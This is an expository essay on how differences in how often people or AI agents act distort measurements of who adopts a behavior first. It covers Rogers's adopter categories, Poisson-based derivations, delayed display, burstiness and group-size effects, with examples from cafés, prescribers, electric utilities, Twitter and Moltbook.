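# How activity levels distort measurements of who adopts a behavior first

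## What it means to adopt a behavior first

Diffusion research is the study of how new ideas, products and habits spread through a population. It developed within rural sociology in the American Midwest in the 1920s and 1930s, when researchers wanted to know why some farmers planted hybrid seed years before their neighbors. Researchers now ask who was first to adopt, and why, about new words on social networks, new drugs in medical practice and new habits among software agents.

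The date when someone first adopts a behavior depends partly on how often they act. Someone who posts fifty times a day has fifty chances a day to use a new word, and will tend to use it sooner than someone who posts once a week, even if both are equally keen on new words. An *activity artifact* is a difference in measured earliness or influence that comes only from differences in how often people act.

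### The vocabulary, in a café

Suppose a café records every purchase on loyalty cards and starts to offer oat milk on 1 March. An *agent* is any unit whose actions somebody records, which here means a customer but could elsewhere be an account, a firm or a piece of software. An *action* is one recorded thing an agent does, such as buying a drink. An agent's *activity rate* is the number of actions it takes per unit of calendar time, so a regular who buys two drinks every working day has a rate of ten a week. An agent's *adoption time* is the time of its first recorded action that shows the new behavior. A customer who first orders oat milk at the café on 9 March has an adoption time of 9 March, even if they have drunk it at home for years.

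The *opportunity count* is the number of actions in which the agent could have shown the behavior. It is often smaller than the agent's total number of actions. The regular's orange juice does not count, since nobody puts oat milk in it, and neither does any coffee from before 1 March. Researchers call an adjustment for this count "exposure normalization", a term that can be confused with *social exposure*, which is an agent's contact with others who have already adopted. A customer who shares a table every morning with a colleague drinking oat-milk lattes has plenty of social exposure, even if the customer buys few coffees.

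The remaining terms come from survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times. The *hazard* is the chance that an agent adopts in a given period, given that it has not adopted before. If 200 customers have yet to try oat milk at the start of April, and 10 of them try it that month, the hazard for April is about 5%. Those 200 are the *risk set*, the agents who are under observation and could still adopt at a given time. It excludes a customer who moved to another city in March and the one who switched on 9 March. *Censoring* means knowing only that an adoption time falls after a certain date or between two dates. If the café's records stop on 30 June, we know only that a customer still on cow's milk switches after that day, if at all.

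### From dates to labels

Everett Rogers (2003), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, the field's best-known textbook, defines innovativeness as the degree to which an individual or other unit adopts new ideas earlier than the other members of its system. This definition depends only on the timing of adoption. For most innovations, the running total of adopters follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then gradually levels off. The number of new adopters in each period follows a roughly bell-shaped curve. Rogers divides this curve into five categories using the mean adoption time and the standard deviation, which measures how widely adoption times vary around the mean. Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava (1990), in *Determination of Adopter Categories by Using Innovation Diffusion Models*, give the cutoffs as follows.

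| Category | Share of adopters | Adoption time |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | first 2.5% | more than two standard deviations before the mean |
| Early adopters | next 13.5% | between two and one standard deviations before the mean |
| Early majority | next 34% | from one standard deviation before the mean up to the mean |
| Late majority | next 34% | from the mean to one standard deviation after it |
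| Laggards | last 16% | more than one standard deviation after the mean |

If a product has 1,000 eventual buyers, who buy on average 20 months after launch with a standard deviation of 6 months, the innovators are the 25 or so who buy before month 8. The early adopters are the roughly 135 who buy between months 8 and 14.

Mahajan and colleagues object to this scheme because many products do not follow a bell curve, and because Rogers gives no reason why every product should have 2.5% innovators and 16% laggards. They prefer to divide adopters at the points where a fitted diffusion curve changes its bend. Peterson proposed another alternative in 1973, which uses the adoption dates themselves to determine the number and size of the groups. All these methods divide an ordered list of adoption dates, and none accounts for how many chances to adopt each adopter had before the recorded date. Dividing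 the list also doesn't test whether its order is meaningful, because any list of dates has a first 2.5%, even if the order is pure luck.

Health services use the labels anyway, but they do not all measure time the same way. *Ready, set, go!* applied Rogers's percentages to health-care sites that took up a training program for family caregivers. Fifty-one sites launched it between January and September 2021, so the first 16%, the innovators and early adopters, amounted to eight sites. In so small a group, a delay of a few weeks at one site could change its label. *Diffusion of a micronutrient home fortification program for infants and toddlers* ranked caregivers in rural western China by the time between first hearing of a food supplement and first feeding it to a child. A caregiver who heard of the supplement a year after everyone else and used it the next day would be an innovator by this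 measure but a laggard by calendar date.

The online counterpart of Rogers's categories is a list of the first *k* users of a word, product or link, where *k* is a small number chosen by the researcher. *The Role of Network and Identity in the Diffusion of Hashtags* (2024) takes the first ten users of each hashtag on Twitter. Counting starts when the hashtag enters a period of steady use, with roughly a thousand uses or more and no gap as long as a month, so someone who coined the tag in an earlier, quieter period is left off the list. In *Identification and modeling of discoverers in online social systems*, Medo, Mariani and colleagues (2015) take the 1% of items that ended up most popular on a site, such as DVDs reviewed on Amazon or pages bookmarked on Delicious, and credit the first five users who collected each one.

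A softer definition of adopting first has no cutoff and gives later adopters less credit. In *Trend Makers and Trend Spotters in a Mobile Application*, Sha, Quercia and colleagues (2013) studied iCoolhunt, an app where people posted photos of things they thought were cool and voted on each other's photos. When a photo became a trend, each voter earned half as much credit as the voter just before them.

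Users can get onto such lists just by collecting every new item quickly. Medo and colleagues describe the extreme case of a user who sets up a program to check the site constantly and collect each item as it appears. That user would be among the first five to collect every future hit, even without any ability to predict which items will become popular.

### One date, two accounts

The ordinary case is less extreme and harder to notice. Suppose two accounts first use a new word on the tenth day of its circulation. One posts ten times a day and the other once a day, and any of their posts could have included the word. A list of first users by date ranks them as equals, even though by the end of the ninth day the busy account had written ninety posts without the word and the quiet account only nine.

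Now suppose instead that each account uses the word in its tenth post. The busy account gets there on the first day and the quiet one on the tenth, and the list by date puts the busy account nine days ahead. Opportunity by opportunity, the two behaved identically. (A single word proves little about either account, since either may simply have been lucky, but over many accounts simple probability predicts that the busy ones will crowd the top of the list.)

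A ratio of ten to one is small for a real platform. On iCoolhunt, Sha and colleagues found that 1,301 of 9,316 users voted more than once, and that these users cast 94% of all votes. Activity is similarly uneven among AI agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, 28.7% of the posting agents posted exactly once and the median agent posted three times, while the top 1% wrote 31.7% of all posts. *The Status Gradient of Trends in Social Media* (Rotabi and Kleinberg, 2016), a study of new words on Amazon, Reddit and several other sites, notes that very active users are overrepresented in trends because they are overrepresented in all activity.

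Zullig, Bhatia and colleagues (2019), in *Adoption of direct-acting antiviral medications for hepatitis C*, sorted 6,712 American prescribers into Rogers's categories by how soon after release they first prescribed either of two new drugs. Gastroenterologists and liver specialists had about 18% higher odds than primary care clinicians of being in an earlier category. Zullig and colleagues suggest that practitioners in the relevant specialty may simply adopt faster, but the result is ambiguous.

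Specialists may be more willing to prescribe, but the comparison adjusted only for sex, region and local income, not for how many hepatitis C patients each prescriber treats. A liver specialist may see as many of these patients in a week as a family doctor sees in a year. If so, the specialist had more occasions to write a first prescription and would tend to write it earlier even without being more willing, so the date of that prescription cannot separate willingness from patient numbers. The raw counts also do not consistently show specialists adopting earlier, since 2.8% of the primary care prescribers were innovators, compared with 2.1% of the gastroenterologists and liver specialists.

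### Three questions for one list

People use lists of early adopters to find out who adopted first by date, who is readiest to adopt at each opportunity, and who caused others to adopt. Much of the confusion goes away once an analyst says which of these questions a list should answer. The right question depends on the decision at hand, and an answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

If the record is complete, sorting accounts by the date they adopted a behavior shows who was first by the calendar. Activity levels don't distort this order. An account that used a word on Monday used it before an account that used it on Wednesday, even if the Monday account posts constantly. Someone tracing where a rumor entered a network needs this order, with no correction for activity.

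Readiness concerns the *adoption probability per action*, which is the chance that an agent who has not yet adopted the behavior will first use it in any given action. The two accounts in the example both used the word in their tenth post, so nothing suggests that one was readier than the other, even if they posted it on different dates. To estimate readiness, an analyst needs the opportunity count as well as the adoption time. For this reason, Medo and colleagues compare each user's early finds with the total number of items that user collected.

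To learn who caused others to adopt a behavior, an analyst needs evidence about what the others would have done if the early adopter had not adopted it. Adoption dates don't provide that evidence, but researchers sometimes include influence in their definitions of early adopters. *The Role of Network and Identity in the Diffusion of Hashtags* describes a hashtag's initial adopters as users whom earlier use probably did not influence and who probably did influence later adopters. It then identifies them as the first ten users after the start date, which assumes that these users influenced later ones. The assumption may often be right, since later users can only copy what came before them, but a very active account can qualify by using many hashtags early, whether or not it influences anyone.

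Rogers was skeptical of inferring influence from early adoption. In Rogers's account, the most innovative member of a system often looks deviant to the others and has little credibility, so does little to persuade them. Opinion leaders do the persuading, and others respect them partly because they keep to the group's norms. Rogers's example is Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of two hundred families, where a health worker spent two years urging households to boil their drinking water and persuaded eleven. The women she concentrated on included one whom villagers regarded as sickly and another they regarded as an outsider. Both boiled their water, but their neighbors didn't see them as models to follow.

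Medo and colleagues also separate early adoption from influence. Most of the sites in their data gave users no way to influence one another directly, yet some users were consistently early to choose items that later became popular. They call these users discoverers, to distinguish them from opinion leaders. Sha and colleagues further separate trend makers, who upload the photos that become popular, from trend spotters, who vote for those photos early.

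Even the word "innovator" can refer either to why people adopt or to how early they do. In a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, the hazard of adoption at time *t* is *p* + *qF*(*t*). Here *F*(*t*) is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, *p* is the constant influence of outside sources such as advertising, and *q* measures how strongly earlier adopters influence the rest. Bass's innovators are the people who adopt through *p*. Mahajan and colleagues stress that such people can appear at any stage of the process, and derive their share over a product's whole life as (*p*/*q*) ln(1 + *q*/*p*). That share is about 26% of buyers for black-and-white television sets, where *q*/*p* was 9.0, and about 5% for electric refrigerators, where it was 85.7. Rogers's innovators are the first 2.5% of buyers of either product. Two analysts using these different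 definitions could describe largely different people as the innovators among refrigerator buyers.

People who rely on these lists seldom say which answer they want. According to Mahajan and colleagues, marketers use adopter categories to identify likely first customers, plan how to reach later groups and predict whether a product will keep selling. A firm choosing whom to offer a new product should care about readiness. If it is giving away samples in the hope that people will talk about the product, it should care about cause, and Los Molinas shows the danger of confusing the two. Public health agencies face the same choice when they decide which clinics or households to approach. Researchers who study platforms often ask where trends begin. Rotabi and Kleinberg, for example, ask whether new words move from a community's core outward or from its margins inward.

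Evaluators of AI agents have come to the problem more recently. In June 2026, thousands of AI agents began leaving notes on a small public wiki to help one another through a timed test. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, found that a newly arrived agent chose its page, username and wording roughly in proportion to how often each appeared in what it could see. When two in ten of the most recent names contained the word "Scout", about two in ten newcomers put "Scout" in theirs. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that whoever writes first, or writes while the others are quiet, sets the convention for those who come later. Evaluators therefore have good reason to look for the first agent to show a bad habit. Activity complicates that search, because an agent that writes more often can be more likely to be first and, since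 it fills more of what the others see, more likely to be copied.

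## Why agents that act more often appear to adopt earlier

An agent's adoption time is the earliest date on which it shows the behavior. If an account uses a new word thirty times in a month, only the first of those posts sets its adoption time, and the first of thirty random moments tends to fall near the start of the month. Basic probability is enough to calculate how near, and how many busy agents an analyst should expect among the early adopters when all agents are equally ready to adopt.

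### The earliest of several random dates

Suppose an account uses a word *n* times in a period of length *T*, and each use falls at a random moment, independently of the others. A single use comes after time *t* with probability 1 − *t*/*T*. The first use comes after *t* only if all *n* uses do, which has probability (1 − *t*/*T*)ⁿ. Integrating that probability from 0 to *T* gives the average date of the first use, *T*/(*n* + 1).

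The *n* random moments divide the period into *n* + 1 gaps, which all have the same average length because nothing distinguishes one from another. The first use comes at the end of the first gap, so on average it falls 1/(*n* + 1) of the way through the period, which is earlier for agents that act more often.

In a 30-day month, a single use falls on day 15 on average, the first of two on day 10, the first of nine on day 3, and the first of twenty-nine on day 1. Each additional use moves the expected first date earlier by a smaller amount, from five days for the second use to about fifty minutes for the twenty-ninth.

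This calculation takes the number of uses as given, though, and an account may use a word often because its owner likes the word. Isolating the effect of activity requires a model in which agents differ only in how often they act.

### When every action carries the same chance

Suppose an agent acts at random moments, λ times a day on average, regardless of when it last acted (a Poisson process). If each action leads to adoption with probability *p*, the agent adopts on its (1/*p*)th action on average, which is the hundredth if *p* is 0.01. Its activity rate affects only how many days those actions take.

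The probability that the agent takes exactly *k* actions in *t* days is exp(−λ*t*)(λ*t*)ᵏ/*k*!, and the probability that none of those *k* actions shows the new behavior is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Multiplying the two and summing over all *k* gives the probability that the agent has not adopted by time *t*, which simplifies to exp(−λ*pt*). Adoption times therefore follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/(λ*p*), and the agent's hazard of adopting is constant at λ*p* per day.

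Only the product λ*p* appears in that result. An agent that acts ten times a day with *p* = 0.01 has the same distribution of adoption times as one that acts once a day with *p* = 0.1. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish these two agents from adoption dates alone, however many they collect or however accurate the dates are, even though the second agent is ten times as likely to adopt each time it acts.

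The same hazards determine each agent's chance of being first. Agent *i* is the first adopter at time *t* if it adopts then and nobody has adopted earlier. Multiplying *i*'s hazard by the probability that nobody has adopted before *t*, then integrating over *t*, gives *i*'s chance of being first as its λ*p* divided by the sum of λ*p* over all agents. If *p* is the same for everyone, it cancels, and an agent's chance of being first is its share of all actions.

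*The effects of network structure, competition and memory time on social spreading* (2016), by Gleeson, O'Sullivan and colleagues, describes a very similar model for Twitter. Each user tweets as a Poisson process at a rate that depends on how well connected the user is. Each tweet introduces a new meme, such as a hashtag, with a fixed probability, and otherwise copies something the user has already seen. This probability is the same for every user, so a user who tweets ten times as often introduces ten times as many memes on average.

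Gleeson and colleagues' model also gives a reason to doubt the assumption of equal *p* for behaviors people copy. A user who follows many accounts receives more memes competing for each retweet, so is less likely to pass on any particular one. If more active users also follow more accounts, they would be less likely to adopt a given meme each time they act, and the artifact would be smaller than the simple formula predicts.

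### A thousand agents

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 agents, 100 heavy agents act ten times a day and 900 light agents act once a day. Each action by an agent that has not yet adopted the behavior has a 1% chance of being its first use. All the agents are equally ready to adopt, and all eventually do.

| | 100 heavy agents | 900 light agents |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day, each agent | 10 | 1 |
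| Average number of actions up to adoption | 100 | 100 |
| Average time to adoption | 10 days | 100 days |
| Chance that the group supplies the first adopter | 53% | 47% |
| Expected number among the first 25 adopters | 13 | 12 |
| Expected number among the first 160 adopters | 67 | 93 |
| Share of the group among the first 160 | 67% | 10% |

The heavy agents take 1,000 of the population's 1,900 daily actions, which gives the 53% in the table. The first adoption comes after about 76 minutes on average. The first 25 adopters, who are the innovators on Rogers's scale, take about a day and a third to appear. Roughly half of them are heavy agents, although heavy agents make up only a tenth of the population.

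The first 160 adopters correspond to Rogers's innovators and early adopters together. It takes about eleven days to reach that number, and by then two-thirds of the heavy agents have adopted and only a tenth of the light ones. The heavy agents' share of *new* adopters has meanwhile dropped, because most of them have already left the risk set. (For the same reason the average hazard of the remaining agents falls, although no individual's hazard changes.)

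The last 160 adopters are virtually all light agents. They adopt after about day 173, and a given heavy agent has about a three in a hundred million chance of not having adopted by then. An analyst who compared the innovators with the laggards in this population would find a very large difference in activity and could easily report it as a difference in character.

The artifact can also hide a real difference in the opposite direction. Suppose the light agents were twice as ready to adopt as the heavy ones, with a 2% chance of adopting per action. Each heavy agent would still be five times as likely as each light agent to be the first adopter.

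Unequal activity can also distort comparisons between platforms. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compared two weeks of activity on Moltbook and Reddit and found that the busiest 1% of authors produced 47.7% of all posts and comments on Moltbook, against 13.5% on Reddit. If every post and comment were an equal opportunity to adopt, that 1% would be the first to adopt nearly half of all new behaviors on Moltbook and about one in seven on Reddit. A researcher could then conclude that AI agents have a small group of innovators and people do not, even if the platforms differed only in how concentrated their activity was.

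The most prolific poster that *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* found on Moltbook wrote 10,235 posts in 60 days, about one every eight minutes. With a 1% chance of adopting a new behavior at each post, such an agent would adopt it after about 14 hours on average, while the median agent, with its three posts, would have a 3% chance of adopting it before the record ended. The range is even wider when comments are included. *Form Without Function* (2026) counted more than 900,000 posts and comments from each of Moltbook's two busiest agents, while the median agent contributed four.

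### Repeating the measurement

In the population of 1,000, selecting only the agents that are early across many behaviors increases the bias toward heavy agents, even though it reduces the large role that luck plays in a single list of early adopters. Over 20 independent behaviors, a heavy agent is among the first 160 adopters about 13 times and a light agent about twice.

If the analyst keeps every agent that was early for at least 10 of the 20 behaviors, the list will contain about 96 of the 100 heavy agents and almost certainly none of the 900 light ones. Repetition averages out luck and leaves the difference in activity. The list would be stable and would predict quite well who will adopt the twenty-first behavior early, so it would pass the checks that usually reassure people that a trait is real.

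Medo and colleagues account for activity in their search for discoverers. They first assume that every collected item is equally likely to be an early find of a future hit, so a user's expected number of early finds is proportional to the number of items collected. About 0.5% of the collected items in their Amazon data were early finds, so a user with 283 items should make about 1.4 by chance, and a user with a tenth as many should make about 0.14. A raw count would therefore favor the busier user tenfold on average, even if both were equally good at spotting hits.

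### Deciding first and showing it later

So far each action has been a new chance to adopt, which suits behaviors like word choice, where a writer may use a new word in one post and not in the next. Other adoptions begin with a decision that isn't recorded when it is made. The café customer decides at home to switch to oat milk, and the loyalty card records the switch at the next visit. Customers who visit more often therefore tend to have earlier recorded dates, even when they decide at the same time as everyone else.

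In *delayed display*, unlike *per-action adoption*, the recorded adoption time is the decision time plus the wait until the next action. If actions follow a Poisson process with rate λ, that wait averages 1/λ, because the average time to the next action is the same from any starting point. In the example population, heavy agents would wait an average of 2.4 hours and light agents a day. Light agents would appear to adopt about 22 hours later than heavy ones on average, compared with 90 days later under per-action adoption.

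How much 22 hours matters depends on how widely the decision times are spread. If the decision times of all 1,000 agents follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 days, about 17% of heavy agents and 16% of light ones will be among the first 160 adopters, so the analyst can mostly ignore activity. With a standard deviation of one day, the figures are about 31% and 14%.

If everyone decides at the same instant, say because a platform switches on a feature that all its users had been asking for, the figures are 67% and 10%, the same as with per-action adoption. This is because the adoption times are again exponential, with hazards in a ratio of ten to one. Adoption is a hundred times faster, however, so the first 160 agents adopt in under three hours. Delayed display therefore distorts the measurements most when a fashion moves quickly. For example, someone who is slow to read the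 news will seem late to a joke that circulates for only an afternoon, regardless of what they thought of it.

The delay can also be long because the actions are rare. Rose and Joskow (1988), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, give the example of two growing electric utilities, one with 1,000 megawatts of capacity and one with 100. Both grow by 10% a year, add capacity in 100-megawatt units, and will use a new kind of boiler at the first opportunity. The large utility builds a unit next year, but the small one may not build for ten years. Rose and Joskow call the two equally innovative and attribute the whole gap to opportunity.

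Delayed display and per-action adoption call for different corrections, and using the wrong one distorts the comparison. With per-action adoption, heavy and light agents both adopt on their hundredth action on average, so counting actions instead of days removes the apparent difference between them. With delayed display, two agents may both decide on day 30, after the heavy one has taken about 300 actions without the behavior and the light one about 30. An analyst who counted actions would conclude that the heavy agent was ten times as reluctant. Comparing how many actions heavy and light agents took before adopting helps indicate which process is at work, though real cases will often mix the two.

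Delay can distort estimates of how much persuasion people need, as well as estimates of when they adopt. *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion* (Berry, Cameron and colleagues, 2017) describes three friends who all watch one another. One adopts unprompted, and each of the other two will adopt on seeing a single adopter. Whichever of those two checks second will see that both friends have adopted, and will appear from the record to have needed two examples. Someone who checks rarely is more likely to check second, so inactive people can appear harder to persuade than they are.

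Berry and colleagues tracked 50 hashtags among 3.2 million Twitter users. For about 20% of first uses, it was unclear how many contacts the user had needed to see using the hashtag before adopting it. For about two in five hashtags, different ways of handling this uncertainty led to opposite conclusions about whether seeing more adopters encouraged people to adopt.

### Bursts and silences

People act in bursts, unlike events in a Poisson process. Someone might answer eleven emails in a row and then none until the next morning. *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* compares two series of events with the same average gap. Very long gaps are extremely rare in the Poisson series, while the other series alternates between clusters of events and gaps that can last many times the average. Researchers have found the bursty pattern in logs of emails, phone calls and text messages,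 according to the review in *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026). One common explanation is that people do urgent tasks first and leave the rest waiting.

Burstiness lengthens the wait between a decision and the next action, even if the number of actions per day stays the same. Masuda and Hiraoka (2020), in *Waiting-time paradox in 1922*, translate an essay by the Japanese physicist Torahiko Terada, who studied this effect on Tokyo's trams. Trams passed Terada's observation point every two and a half minutes on average but came in bunches. A passenger who arrives at a random moment is more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one, because long gaps take up more of the day.

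The average wait from a random moment to an agent's next action is the average squared gap between actions divided by twice the average gap. This equals half the average gap multiplied by 1 + *c*², where *c* is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. The average wait is therefore half the average gap for a perfectly regular agent (*c* = 0) and the full average gap for a Poisson agent (*c* = 1).

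Three agents that each post ten times a day can take very different amounts of time to show a decision. If one posts exactly every 2.4 hours, a decision made at a random moment shows up after 1.2 hours on average. If another posts at random times, the average delay is 2.4 hours. If the third writes all ten posts one minute apart each morning and then logs off, the average delay is almost 12 hours, about the same as for an agent that posts once a day on a regular schedule.

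If the gaps have heavier tails, the average wait can be infinite though the average gap is finite, as Masuda and Hiraoka show for gaps that follow certain power laws. An analyst will never measure an infinite wait, because any real record ends, but a few very long gaps may dominate the average wait.

Per-action adoption is much less sensitive to timing. An agent with *p* = 0.01 passes through about a hundred gaps between actions before it adopts, and the long and short gaps largely average out. The agent that writes ten posts each morning would take about 10 days on average, almost the same as the agent that posts at random. Burstiness may still matter, because a raw count of a bursty agent's actions can overstate its opportunities to adopt. For example, ten replies in one argument about football are unlikely to be ten separate chances to adopt a new word for a kind of pasta.

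AI agents can post at regular intervals or in bursts. According to *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, prompts them to post on a fixed schedule, every 30 minutes by default. People can also prompt their agents whenever they like. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) classes agents as regular when their coefficient of variation is between 0.3 and 0.5, and as irregular when it is between 1 and 2. By the formula above, a regular agent waits a little over half its average gap, and an irregular one waits between 1 and 2.5 times its average gap. Two agents with the same number of posts could therefore differ more than fourfold in how late they seem to adopt a behavior.

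Correcting for this effect separately for each agent is often impossible. *The Moltbook Illusion* requires at least five posts to estimate how much the time between an author's posts varies, and 82.4% of the authors in its data had posted fewer.

### Why large groups have early first adopters

A heavy agent that acts ten times a day is mathematically the same as ten light agents sharing one name. Under per-action adoption, the first adoption in a group of *m* agents with equal hazard *h* comes after 1/(*mh*) on average. The average light agent in the example takes 100 days to adopt, but the first of the 900 adopts after 2 hours and 40 minutes. With only nine such agents, the first would take eleven days. Dating a group's adoption by its first adopter therefore makes larger groups appear to adopt earlier.

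Larger groups tend to have earlier first adopters even without a chance of adoption at each action. If decision times follow a bell curve, the first of 10 people decides on average about 1.5 standard deviations before the mean, the first of 100 about 2.5 and the first of 1,000 about 3.2. With a standard deviation of 30 days, that is 46, 75 and 97 days ahead of the typical member, who decides on the same date in all three groups. The lead keeps growing with group size, but more and more slowly.

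Ecologists found this problem in records of when birds arrive in spring. *Bird migration times, climate change, and changing population sizes* found that the first recorded arrival of each species had come 0.20 days later each decade, while the average arrival had come 0.78 days earlier. Most of the discrepancy arose because fewer birds were migrating, which made an exceptionally early arrival less likely. A researcher with only the first dates would have wrongly concluded that the birds were migrating later.

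In *Ten best practices for effective phenological research*, a guide to studying the timing of seasonal events, Primack, Gallinat and colleagues (2023) add that a change in how hard people look has a similar effect. They generally recommend using an event's peak instead of its first or last date. For a group of adopters, the closest equivalent is the median adoption time, which doesn't get earlier just because the group is bigger.

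Cities differ in how many users they have and how much each user posts. In the Twitter data used in *Diffusion of Lexical Change in Social Media* (Eisenstein, O'Connor and colleagues, 2012), New York had four times as many active users as the San Francisco area and 200 times as many as Yakima, Washington. The average user contributed 55 messages to the data in New York and 21 in the San Francisco area. New York therefore produced roughly ten times as many messages as San Francisco. If every message were equally likely to contain a new word, the word would appear in New York before San Francisco about ten times out of eleven.

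This complicates tests of theories about how language spreads, such as the cascade model, which holds that new words pass from the largest cities to the next largest and so on down. Dates of first use would show that pattern even if no word ever traveled from one city to another. Eisenstein and colleagues instead measure the share of each city's active users who use a word in a given week. They also adjust for how much each city's users write, since a person who writes more messages in a week is more likely to use any given word at least once.

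In 1968, the economist Edwin Mansfield proposed a test for companies that treats a large firm as a group of small ones. According to Rose and Joskow, a large firm counts as more progressive under this test only if it responds to an innovation faster than the earliest of a group of small, independent firms with the same combined size. If the large firm only matches the earliest small firm, its size is enough to explain the timing.

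Rose and Joskow applied a similar idea to 144 electric utilities that built power plants between 1950 and 1980. They studied two types of high-pressure boiler, and in a standard analysis large utilities adopted both types earlier. They then looked only at the occasions when a utility was building a new unit and so had to choose a boiler. This halved the estimated effect of size for the less radical boiler, which 93 of the utilities adopted. The estimate for the more radical one changed by only 10 to 20%, but just 39 utilities adopted it and the estimates are noisy.

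In the better-measured case, about half of the apparent innovativeness of large utilities came from building more often. The other half remained after the correction, and Rose and Joskow offer plausible reasons for it, such as in-house engineers and a greater ability to absorb the cost of one bad plant. The correction also clarified differences that size had obscured. Utilities with expensive fuel, which had the most to gain from an efficient boiler, tended to adopt earlier, as did investor-owned utilities compared with municipal and cooperative ones.

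## Deciding whether activity is an error or part of the answer

Before choosing a correction, an analyst has to decide whether activity distorts the answer or is part of it. Rose and Joskow wanted to know which utilities were readier to use a new boiler, so they removed the effect of how often utilities build. A boiler manufacturer forecasting next year's orders would keep that effect, because a utility that builds often will probably order sooner whether or not it is especially keen.

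### Heavy users as early adopters

Marketing researchers have reported since the 1960s that the heaviest users of a type of product tend to be early buyers of new versions of it. *A Reconceptualization of the Innovativeness Construct* (Burgers, 1988) cites five works from 1964 to 1983 that found this. Few other characteristics had been linked to early adoption as consistently. For example, in a tally by Rogers that Burgers reproduces, 17 studies found early adopters to be less dogmatic than other people and 19 did not.

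Heavy users are also easy to find, because a shop's records show who buys a lot of coffee but not who is open-minded. Some marketers therefore treat usage as a trait worth targeting. The marketing company Catalina tracked the purchases of more than 41 million consumers. It found that 1.5% of them accounted for 80% of the sales volume of the average new product, according to the trade publication MediaPost. Sales are less concentrated among buyers than this suggests, because most shoppers never buy a given new product. If 3% of them buy it, the 1.5% are half of its buyers. The figure also concerns how much people bought, not how soon.

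The opposing view is that heavy users adopt early because they have more occasions to adopt. Burgers considers this explanation alongside a second one, in which frequent use makes people more interested in a product. They then keep up with what is new, so they can decide without waiting to hear what their friends think.

Burgers tested both explanations in a survey of 144 administrative and clerical staff at the University of New Orleans, who answered questions about personal computers, movies and restaurants. Heavy users tended to adopt early for movies and restaurants, with standardized coefficients of 0.71 and 0.49 (zero would mean no relationship). For computers the coefficient was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. We would expect this pattern if the number of purchase occasions matters most. Someone who goes to the movies every week has more chances to see a new film, but heavy computer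 users don't buy computers more often than light users. Burgers suggests that the familiar link between usage and early adoption may simply reflect more frequent purchase occasions.

The explanation based on interest had less support. Frequent moviegoers were more interested in movies, and people with more interest were more likely to decide independently. But independent deciders did not adopt earlier in any of the three categories.

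However, Burgers's results for movies and restaurants are hard to interpret because the main measures of early adoption rise with the number of outings, even among people with no particular taste for novelty. The movie measure was how many of ten major releases from 1986 a person had seen, and the restaurant measure was how many places a person had tried for the first time in the past six months. Burgers also asked how soon after release people had seen each movie, and the coefficient was still 0.46 among the 91 people with usable answers. This avoids the problem with counting, but frequent moviegoers still tend to see new movies sooner because they go more often. The null result for computers is more informative, though it comes from one product category in a small sample.

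### Who buys a new brand

Tanusondjaja, Trinh and Romaniuk (2016), in *Exploring the past behaviour of new brand buyers*, examined brand launches, including premium brands and supermarkets' own labels, in six categories of packaged goods in the UK. They studied what each new brand's buyers had bought before the launch. These buyers were more likely to have been heavy buyers of the category and, if the new brand had a parent brand, of the parent too. After the launch, though, most of them bought the new brand only lightly. Tanusondjaja and colleagues conclude that new brands tend to join the set of brands that heavy buyers already choose among.

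Both halves of this finding would follow if every purchase had the same chance of going to the new brand. Suppose 100 heavy buyers each buy coffee 40 times a year, 900 light buyers each buy it 4 times, and each purchase has a 2% chance of going to the new brand. A heavy buyer would have a 55% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) of buying the brand at least once in the year, and a light buyer would have an 8% chance (1 − 0.98⁴). About 55 heavy buyers and 70 light buyers would therefore buy the brand. Heavy buyers would make up 44% of its customers but only 10% of all coffee buyers, and those who bought the brand would buy it about 1.4 times on average, out of 40 coffee purchases.

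Even if heavy buyers made only 1% of their purchases from the brand, they would still make up about 32% of its customers. To find out whether heavy or light buyers are readier to buy the brand, an analyst would have to compare the share of each group's purchases that went to it.

The pattern may not be specific to new brands. Dawes (2020), in *The Natural Monopoly effect in brand purchasing*, studied 28 categories of consumer goods in the Netherlands and found that brands with more buyers tend to have lighter category buyers. The same arithmetic can produce this effect. If half of all coffee purchases went to one brand, nearly every heavy buyer and 94% of light buyers would buy it during the year, so its customers would closely resemble the category's customers overall. A small brand's customers would be disproportionately heavy buyers whatever the brand's age, and new brands usually start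 small.

Ehrenberg and Goodhardt examined about 20 launches and found that customers bought the new brand about as often at launch as they did a year or two later, and about as often as customers of established competitors bought theirs. Light buying of a new brand therefore isn't evidence of fading enthusiasm. A better test of whether heavy buyers seek out novelty would compare a new brand with an old one of the same size. If the new brand's customers still skewed more toward heavy buyers, something other than brand size would have to explain the difference.

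Romaniuk, one of the researchers on the UK study, draws a lesson nearly opposite to Catalina's. According to Romaniuk, every new brand's first customers skew toward heavy category buyers, whether or not the brand succeeds. Successful brands attract more buyers of every kind, and heavy buyers alone cannot sustain a brand. A company therefore learns little about its prospects from seeing many heavy buyers among its first customers.

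### Who spots a trend

Sha and colleagues found that trend spotters on the photo-sharing app iCoolhunt were more active than typical users. To identify trends, they measured how many standard deviations each photo's votes in a given week were above its own weekly average, and took the ten highest-scoring photos. An early vote on a trend earned more credit if the photo became more popular. They then divided each user's total credit by the user's total number of votes and called anyone with a score above zero a spotter, so a single vote for a trending photo was enough, even if it came late.

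If every vote had the same chance of landing on a trend, people who voted often would be far more likely to qualify as spotters. With a 10% chance per vote, the chance of qualifying would be 10% for someone who voted once, 65% for someone who voted ten times, and 99.5% for someone who voted fifty times. The comparison group increased the contrast because it could include people who uploaded photos but never voted, and so could not have spotted anything.

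The 671 spotters did vote much more. At the level of daily voting that best separated the two groups, the share of spotters above it was 66 percentage points higher than the share of typical users. But the score itself, which divides by total votes, had a correlation of only 0.01 with daily votes. Busy people were more likely to be spotters, but there is little sign that they were better at spotting. (The scores ranged over more than twenty orders of magnitude, so the correlation depends mostly on the few highest scores and could miss a relationship among everyone else.)

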